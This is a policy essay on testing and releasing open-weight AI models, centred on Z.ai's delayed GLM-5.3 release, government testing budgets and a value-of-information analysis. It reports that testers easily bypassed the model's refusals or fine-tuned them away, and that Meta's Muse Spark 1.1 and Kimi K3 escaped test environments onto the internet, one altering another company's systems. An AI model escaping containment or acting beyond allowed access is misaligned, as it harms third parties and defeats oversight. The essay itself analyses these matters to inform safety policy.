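On August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. A small group of launch partners would get access first. A news article reposted on traeai quotes Z.ai as saying the model's hacking skills "create clear dual-use risks" and that security partners would therefore evaluate it in controlled settings. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

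ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names organisations that had tried the model, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. These may differ from the launch partners. Their trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai announced more than 2,400 on August 14, so nearly all of this work came before the delay.

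Paying customers could apparently also use GLM-5.3 during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists API prices and subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month. If they had access, Z.ai's delay mainly kept people from copying or altering the model.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of August 28, under a new licence that allows commercial use and fine-tuning, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A company must pass a security review only if it has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to offer the model to others as a service. The largest cloud companies would therefore need a review, but smaller hosts would not, and criminals would ignore the licence.

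The delay did little to strengthen the safeguards on downloaded copies. Z.ai had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run their own copies can leave these out. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but Fasano and colleagues usually got past its refusals with simple techniques that failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

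Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release. Concordia AI had worked with Z.ai on a risk-management framework, so Wagner was not neutral, but his claim is narrow and plausible. Moonshot had waited 11 days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. Z.ai waited only about three days longer, so the main novelty was the reason it gave.

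### Why Z.ai waited

Z.ai's explanation was that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking. On its page for the model, the company says this skill developed faster than it expected, and by its own figures the model's ExploitBench score had more than doubled.

Z.ai's treatment of a smaller model supports this explanation. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that by August 27 Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had earlier offered anonymously as Ox Alpha. Flash has 320 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai was still holding back. If Z.ai had been responding to general hostility to Chinese open-weight models, it would have had reason to hold back both. But officials might have worried only about the stronger model, so the comparison doesn't rule out political pressure.

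The outside tests of GLM-5.2 may have made Z.ai more careful, but they probably weren't the main reason for the announcement. CAISI and UK AISI both published their assessments in July, a few weeks before it, so Z.ai could expect them to examine its next model too. But Z.ai's new scores were much more alarming than anything in those reports, and it would have had them even if no government had tested GLM-5.2.

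American pressure is another possible cause. In July the US treasury secretary had said that sanctions on Chinese developers were possible, and Axios reported on the day of the announcement that the Trump administration seemed to be considering regulating open models. A short delay would be an easy way to look responsible. It would also be good advertising, because it would invite comparison with Anthropic's Mythos models, which only vetted organisations could use. Baptista and Chen noted that Z.ai's promise of a "consistent and responsible process" resembled the language of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

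Beijing might also have asked for the delay, although there is no public sign of an order to Z.ai, and the company published the weights on the schedule it had announced. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post in July that analysts thought Chinese regulators might soon act on the security risks of open-weight models.

Z.ai's own test scores are therefore the best-supported explanation for its decision to wait, though political and commercial motives may also have played a part. Z.ai could settle much of the question by publishing the dates of its internal tests and of the decision.

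### Testing before the weights are out

Z.ai's approach is an example of staged release, in which a developer gradually gives more people access. Its own staff try the model first, then selected partners, then customers of a hosted service, and the developer publishes the weights last. Casper and colleagues explain that at each step the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan. For example, if customers discover a prompt that makes the model leak private files, the developer can retrain the model before anyone has a permanent copy.

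Outsiders can also use the interval before a model's weights are released. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, when the company could still have changed its plans. Moonshot kept to the date it had promised, so the test did not delay the release.

The result gave Moonshot little reason to wait, though, because Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits than the leading American models. We therefore can't infer from its release what Moonshot would have done after a much more worrying result.

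Two weeks is enough time for a narrow test but not a full one. The institutes reported on Kimi K3's hacking skill within seven days, but CAISI's broader assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days. If CAISI had gotten access to GLM-5.3 on August 14 and run a narrow set of tests, it could have given Z.ai some results before the weights came out.

A tester who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't remove its refusal training or train it further the way an attacker with a downloaded copy would. A developer could solve this by lending the weights to a trusted tester, who would run them on secured machines and delete them if the developer decided not to publish.

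The developer also has to be willing to act on a bad result, and a promised release date makes that harder because customers expect the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A developer could go further and name the result that would stop a release. For instance, it might promise to keep the weights private if testers could make the model build working browser exploits after a week of further training. Outside testers would then know what to measure, and the public could see whether the developer kept its promise.

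The choice of early partners matters too. The organisations ChinaTechNews names are all Chinese, but the flaws they found include some in Android, Windows and macOS, which American companies maintain. Those companies benefit from the delay only if someone tells them about the flaws in time.

### Rules in Europe and China

The EU AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, unless a model poses "systemic risk". Even if they publish the weights, developers of such models have to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

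The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × (weights used for each token) × (tokens of training text)

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, so its training would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens (10²⁵ / (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³). A model with dangerous hacking skill could therefore fall below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, and test results would be useful evidence for such a decision.

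A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. It acknowledges that they can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release. As Özcan and colleagues explain, it therefore encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

Tests of earlier models could make these duties more demanding in practice. Anthropic's testers removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400 in computing. Z.ai would now struggle to argue that similar refusal training is enough to control the risks of its next model.

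China has had rules for generative AI services since 2023, which Özcan and colleagues say cover open and closed models alike. But these rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected abilities.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that Beijing hasn't decided how far to restrict open releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster points out that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

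China gains a good deal from open releases. They put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and challenge the high prices of American developers. They also let others supply the computing power to run the models, which helps Chinese companies that can't get enough chips.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. To explain why this hadn't happened yet, he cites the joint US–UK test, which found leading Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking. Foreign testing may therefore have made open releases look safer to Beijing. GLM-5.3's results would have the opposite effect. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California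 San Diego, told Shen that China might come to agree with the US that some models are too dangerous to release, especially openly.

### The US exclusion of open weights

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model to trusted partners, and the government uses a classified test to decide which models have advanced hacking skills. The order rejects mandatory licences and approvals. In early August the administration told leading AI companies that the review would not cover open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026).

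Its author, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli, argues that people can alter a published model in so many ways that a government test of the original could be out of date within days. Users might still take the test as official approval, which he calls a "misleading government-approved glow". He also thinks compulsory testing would favour large companies, which can afford months of legal work, over small American developers and research groups. China would benefit if American open models became slower and more expensive to release.

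MacCarthy blames the exclusion partly on a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think that justifies exempting them from safety reviews. Most companies use models for ordinary work, where a model can cause harm whether or not its weights are public.

His best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a mistake in the test set-up and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, the government would review a closed version but not an open one, even though Meta could correct only the closed version after release.

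Oktenli's point about outdated tests is right about safeguards, since a model that refuses every dangerous request in the government's test may refuse none a week later. It is less convincing about capabilities. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Compression makes a model easier to run but usually changes its abilities only slightly, so a test of the original should be a good guide to most of these versions. Further training can add abilities, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But if the original can already build exploits, the government doesn't need to test every derivative to know the ability will be public.

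The government could reduce the risk of false approval by reporting what a model did without declaring it safe. It could also test a version with the refusals removed and include those results.

The burden on small developers is a stronger argument against compulsory licences than against the existing review, which is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days. The government could also limit the review to models that do well on a short screening test, which would exempt most small research groups. MacCarthy warns that the review is "voluntary in name only" because the government could threaten to impose export controls on companies that refuse. A small company might find that threat harder to resist than a large one.

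MacCarthy also argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. This argument is weaker because the developer of a closed model can restrict fine-tuning and look for suspicious requests.

Oktenli would prefer developers to publish tests that others can repeat and digital fingerprints of the files they tested. He wants the government to focus on testing complete systems, including the tools and permissions they have in use. That would help protect a hospital that gives a model access to its network, but it would do little against attackers, who won't submit their systems for testing. The government would therefore still need to test the most capable open-weight models before developers publish them.

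### Safeguards built into the weights

MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model gave instructions, though they may have been wrong. A developer can try to prevent this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide much less of it when someone removes its refusals.

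To do this, the developer runs an automated filter over the training text, deletes the documents it flags, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. Mistakes are hard to avoid because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it would delete 990 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and 19,980 harmless ones. About 95% of the deleted documents would be harmless, and some might have taught the model useful biology. Ten dangerous documents would remain, or 10,000 if the training text contained a billion documents.

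Research from 2025 on filtering training data produced mixed results, which Casper and colleagues reviewed in March 2026. Two groups greatly reduced what their models knew about biological threats. One of them, led by Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the review, used less than 1% of the model's training computation for filtering but deleted many harmless documents. But OpenAI's own researchers reported that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers often don't report how much text they removed or how much computation they used for filtering, so it is hard to tell why one attempt works and another fails.

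Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer removes material on a whole field of science. It has done less to keep models from learning narrow scientific topics, perhaps because a model can infer a few missing facts from the rest of the data. It also doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests.

Filtering training text is a poor way to limit a model's hacking ability, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Filtering the original training text might not have prevented GLM-5.3's improvement, because Z.ai added the new skill in later training, partly by rewarding the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai could leave that training out of its next model, but this would make the model less useful to defenders, and another group could add the training back.

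Filtering also takes longer to change than refusal training. A developer that learns in July that its model's refusals are weak can retrain them for an August release, but if it learns that the model contains too much knowledge about pathogens, it generally has to wait for its next base model. The developer also may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

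Outside testers can help by trying to teach a published model what its developer filtered out of the training data. If a few hundred documents restore the knowledge, the filter is not worth repeating in later models. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that training expensive. A filter that forced an attacker to spend months collecting specialist data would be a large improvement on refusals that Anthropic removed for $4,400. Testers should also give the model the missing documents to read while it works, because an attacker who already has them may not need to retrain it.

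## Do these uses justify sustained public spending?

Decision theorists can estimate what a test is worth before anyone pays for it. This worth, called the value of information, is the outcome people can expect if they decide after seeing the test results, minus the outcome they can expect without them. If a test costs more than that, the money would do more good elsewhere.

### What one test is worth

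Suppose a new open-weight model may be good enough at hacking to do serious damage. A defence campaign, such as an urgent drive to update hospitals' software, costs 10 units. It prevents a loss of 50 units if the model is dangerous, but wastes the 10 units if the model is harmless.

If there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, doing nothing costs 15 units on average (0.3 × 50), so the government should run the campaign, which costs 10. With a perfect test, it would run the campaign only when the model was dangerous, at an average cost of 3 units (0.3 × 10), so the test saves 7. If the chance of danger is 90%, the government would very likely need the campaign anyway, so the test saves only 1 unit, lowering the average cost from 10 to 9.

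If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the value of a perfect test is

min(10, 50*p*) − 10*p*

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The value peaks at 8 units when *p* is 20%. At that point the campaign costs exactly as much as the average loss it would prevent, so without a test the government has no reason to prefer either choice.

A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision, for instance because a law already requires the campaign or there is no money for it. The US government may have come close to this with a closed model in June 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Claude Fable 5 days before Anthropic had to take it offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

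Real tests also take time and are sometimes wrong. Suppose the damage from a dangerous model would spread evenly over ten months, so that each month of waiting allows 5 units of damage if the model is dangerous. Suppose also that an imperfect test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The table shows what each test is worth under these assumptions.

| Chance of danger | Perfect test, immediate | Perfect test, after one month | Imperfect test, immediate |
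|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 7 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The imperfect test is worthless when a model is very unlikely or very likely to be dangerous, because the result wouldn't change whether the government should run the campaign. If the chance of danger before testing is 2%, only 14% of flagged models would be dangerous, which is too few to justify the campaign. If it is 90%, a model that passes still has a two-in-three chance of being dangerous, so the government should run the campaign anyway. Testers should therefore concentrate on models whose danger is in doubt, such as a new leading model with unknown hacking skill.

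In the same example, a perfect test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about four and a half months when the chance of danger is 30%, or less than about a week when it is 90%. A faster test is therefore most valuable for models that already look dangerous. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, defenders were much closer to the 90% case, so it made little sense for them to wait for CAISI's report.

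### What governments spend

For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought CAISI's 2026 budget to about $15 million.

The White House's budget request for 2027 would raise CAISI's base funding from $11 million to $28 million, partly to analyse leading Chinese models, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). A House bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, although Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center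 measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In early December 2026, Congress had not settled the budget, and the government was operating under a temporary funding measure due to expire on December 11.

UK AISI has more money than CAISI and a longer funding plan. The British science department, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to "maintain current operations", though inflation will reduce what the flat £60 million can buy. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

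The two institutes do similar work and have little formal power. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also evaluates foreign models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to study Chinese ones for censorship and party propaganda. No statute sets out these duties, so a later administration could drop them. UK AISI can't compel developers either, but in Transformer's view it has more influence within its own government, partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

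Both budgets are single totals that don't separate out open-weight testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, comes closest to a breakdown. It estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The larger figure includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, that would pay for about 39 people to cover open and closed models from all countries.

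IFP gives no price for a single evaluation, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Computing costs far less than staff. At Japan's price of $16.57 per task, one run of ExploitBench's 41 tasks on GLM-5.3 costs about $680. Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated company network with GLM-5.2 cost about $460. Based on IFP's figure, having six people spend a month on an evaluation would cost $175,000, not including the work of building the tests.

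CAISI's funding suggests an upper limit on the average cost of an evaluation. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). Its appropriations for 2024 to 2026 and the loan total $40 million, so even if it had spent everything on those evaluations, the average would be under $1 million. This average is only a loose guide, because many of the evaluations covered American models before release and narrow tests cost less than broad ones. A full evaluation of an open-weight model probably costs between $100,000 and $1 million.

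### What governments add to private testing

Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch AI published tests of GLM-5.3 without a government asking them to. Semafor argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does. Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals, which CAISI did not do with GLM-5.2.

One argument for public money is that a published result can help any number of people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a test costs 20 units and is worth 7 to each of ten hospitals. Together they gain 70, but no single hospital would pay 20 to gain 7. A company that does pay usually has another reason, such as selling security services or competing with the model's developer. There may be no commercial reason to test a model that is dangerous but unprofitable to study. The gaps that Paskov and colleagues found in the testing of open-weight models suggest that private testing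 is not enough.

Governments also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know which software a hostile group is attacking, and can test whether a model would help that group. Experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security take part in CAISI's work through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Open weights are particularly convenient for such work because an agency can copy them to a classified computer with no internet connection and run secret tasks there without the developer finding out.

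Government testing probably adds the most in biology. A good test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen needs specialists who know which details matter, and secure ways of handling the questions and answers. A company that published such a test might give away the information it was trying to protect. The public record is also weakest in biology.

By contrast, IFP thinks industry already tests general abilities well, so it assigns few government staff to that work. CAISI's mathematics and science exams for GLM-5.2 largely overlapped with what Z.ai and private testers publish. The exams provided an independent check, and CAISI needs some of them for its points scale, but they are a sensible place to cut if money is short.

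A tester's independence from the developer's rivals matters most when a finding is alarming. A customer might discount Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but would find the same claim harder to dismiss from CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists says in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* that CAISI has earned strong credibility with industry despite its small budget. Still, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, so a Chinese developer could fairly say that it isn't neutral between countries.

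A public body should also offer continuity, which matters because tracking the capability lag takes years of comparable tests. UK AISI has a budget plan until 2030, but CAISI has been less stable. The White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

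The difficulty of recruiting staff makes this worse. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested hiring them for short tours of duty. That would help fill posts, but continuity would then depend on good records and unchanged test sets.

### How officials have used the results

Officials decide whether CAISI publishes its findings and what to say about them. In May 2026 CAISI deleted its announcement of new testing agreements at the White House's request, CNN reported. In June officials told it to pause public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in mid-July, so the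 pause had either ended by then or did not cover Chinese models.

The Kimi K3 report of July 23 is the clearest example of political use. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, posted that the result showed Kimi K3 behind America's leading models, and credited American innovators and technologists. The comparison was accurate for hacking, the only skill UK AISI and CAISI had tested, but two hacking tests could not support his claim about the lead in advanced AI as a whole. The institutes called their results preliminary. They also found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A small company would have more reason to care about those findings than about the ranking.

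David Sacks, the Trump adviser, cited Kimi K3 in support of light regulation both before and after the test. On July 17 he called its results on a public programming leaderboard "concerning" and argued that the US needed light regulation to stay ahead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). After the hacking report came out, he wrote that the panic over Kimi should end and that light regulation was working, as reported in InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). He favored the same policy whether the Chinese model looked strong or weaker than feared, so, as in the earlier example, the test had no value for that decision.

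Opponents of the administration are selective too. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, quoted the Kimi K3 report's finding about safeguards in a letter to Lutnick but left out the comparison with American models. He also wrote that, according to press reports, CAISI has stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan asked for them. This complaint is more serious, because an adopter can correct for a boastful summary by reading the report but can't use results that officials withhold.

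Lutnick had already presented CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as a victory for American AI and thanked President Trump for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. If a government publicises only results that favour its own industry, foreign readers will eventually stop trusting the tests.

CAISI could make this harder by announcing its tests and publication dates before anyone knows the results. Its summaries could always cover the same points, including a description of the model's capabilities that doesn't compare them with those of American models. Working jointly with UK AISI also helps. If the US government had suppressed the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI would still have known the results and might have published its own report. UK AISI has political ties too, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister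 on AI, but the two governments are unlikely to want to hide the same findings every time.

### Objections to paying for the tests

Some of this money could instead go to defences such as security fixes, which protect people whichever model an attacker uses. Test reports help only if someone acts on them. But CAISI's budget is small compared with the cost of defence. The White House has proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which has already lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. Closing CAISI would offset about 2% of that cut. Testing can also show which defences to buy first. The case for moving the money is much stronger when defenders already know what to fix and lack only the people to do it, as some software maintainers do.

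Testing before release is better because the developer can act on the result, so governments should prefer it whenever they can get access. But CAISI's published agreements are all with American companies, and the government has chosen to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary review. For many Chinese models, CAISI can run a full test only after release. CAISI can reuse the tasks and software it built for closed models, so the extra cost is mostly staff time.

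IFP expects most such tests to last many years before they need major updates, which would keep that cost low. This seems optimistic for hacking tests, since by mid-2026 CAISI had replaced the benchmarks it used in 2025 with harder ones. A sustained programme would have to keep paying for new tasks.

Publishing results might also help attackers. If CAISI announces that a free model is unusually good at building exploits, criminals learn which one to download. For hacking, this probably adds little, because Z.ai itself advertised GLM-5.3's skill and criminals can try several models in an afternoon. The testers can also withhold details that would save an attacker work, such as the prompts that got past a model's refusals. But in biology, few people can judge whether a model's laboratory advice is sound, so a government report that confirmed it could be a real help to an attacker. Those results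 should go to DNA suppliers and health agencies first, and perhaps only to them.

Secrecy also limits the value of testing, because hospitals and software companies can't use results they never see, though intelligence agencies may well find them useful. The June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for testing models' hacking skills, run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, because its reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe models. Semafor makes the opposite case, that the government benefits mainly from learning about new hacking methods early and would want to keep them to itself.

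The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer, because relying on an imperfect test can be worse than ignoring it. In the example with the imperfect test, if the chance of danger is 90% and the government skips the campaign whenever a model passes, its average cost is 16.3 units, compared with 10 if it ignored the test and always ran the campaign. The Kimi K3 result could likewise have left people worse off if Lutnick's post reassured them shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. Khanna also cites a report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the internet in August, a risk the July tests were not designed to measure.

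Testers can reduce this risk by listing what they did not try and estimating when a better-performing model will appear. They can't remove it, because officials and journalists will still quote the headline. If a tester expects a mild result to be misread and nobody is waiting for it, it may be better to delay publication for a week and run a harder test.

### The NTIA's plan of 2024

The US government once had a plan for linking tests to decisions. In 2024 the telecommunications agency NTIA decided against restricting open weights and proposed to monitor them instead. Its *Recommendations* called for the government to collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed one. For each risk, officials would choose the warning signs to watch, the level that should cause concern, and a list of possible responses.

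In its plan, NTIA called the lag between the capabilities of closed and open models the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before a skill appears in public weights. It therefore wanted to test closed models as an early sign of what open ones would soon do. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compared monitoring open models with restricting them and with leaving them alone. Monitoring would preserve the models' benefits and give the government time to hire experts. But NTIA warned that monitoring done badly could drain public money "without substantially mitigating risks".

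NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release, and part of that plan survived. The institute became CAISI in June 2025, with more focus on national security and foreign models, and it now measures the lag regularly. But the results are only weakly tied to government action. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give scores but no threshold for government action. The 2026 executive order directs agencies to set a threshold for hacking skill, but the review built on it excludes open-weight models.

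Advance agreements to act on test results are the cheapest part of the plan to revive. If a health department agreed to require urgent updates once an open-weight model could complete an attack on a simulated hospital network, testers would know what to measure, and their result would determine whether the department required the updates. Without such agreements, CAISI can spend more every year and still produce reports that change very little.

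### Three ways to run a testing programme

A government could test every major open-weight release, only the likely leaders, or only models on which a decision is pending. Paskov and colleagues counted 37 model families released over 16 months, or about 28 a year. The table assumes that a full evaluation takes six people a month and costs $175,000, and that there are six likely leaders and four pending decisions a year. It also includes a mixed programme, in which six people spend a week on a quick test of each family and a month on each leader.

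| Programme | Tests per year | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every major release | 28 full | $4.9 million |
| Likely leaders only | 6 full | $1.1 million |
| Pending decisions only | 4 full | $0.7 million |
| Mixed | 28 quick, 6 full | $2.2 million |

Testing every model would produce the most complete record and catch a dangerous model from an unexpected developer. It would also use a third of CAISI's 2026 budget, mostly on models well behind the leaders. These are like the models in the earlier example that had a 2% chance of being dangerous, for which an imperfect test was worth nothing.

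Testing only the most capable open-weight models directs money to where new dangers are most uncertain, and it is enough to measure the capability lag. But criminals don't always use the best model, as the attacks on South Korean banks with a DeepSeek-powered tool suggest. Companies also adopt cheaper models for ordinary work and want to know how easily someone could hijack them.

Testing only when a decision is pending would give every test a purpose, but a testing body can't hire specialists and build tasks in the week when a minister asks for an answer. It would also miss decisions made outside government, including those of the thousands of companies that choose models every month without telling CAISI. And if officials order a test only when they want support for something they have already decided, the programme will be especially easy to misuse.

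The mixed programme seems best. A quick test could combine one hacking benchmark with one hijacking test, and a model with a surprising score would get a full evaluation. The testers could spend some of their time on worst-case training of one or two leading models a year, and on older models that turn up in real attacks. They should drop a test when nobody can name a decision it might change.

The $2.2 million covers only about six people's time, and is enough only if the government is already paying to build tests for closed models. IFP puts the cost of developing evaluations and standards at $24.6 million a year for a fully equipped CAISI. If open-weight models were the only reason to build those tests, the case for the spending would be much weaker.

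Ten years of the mixed programme would cost about $22 million. A 1% chance of avoiding a bill like the $5 billion one for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would be worth $50 million, more than twice the programme's cost. But American carriers kept buying that equipment despite an early warning, and the tests would also save nothing if nobody acted on their results.
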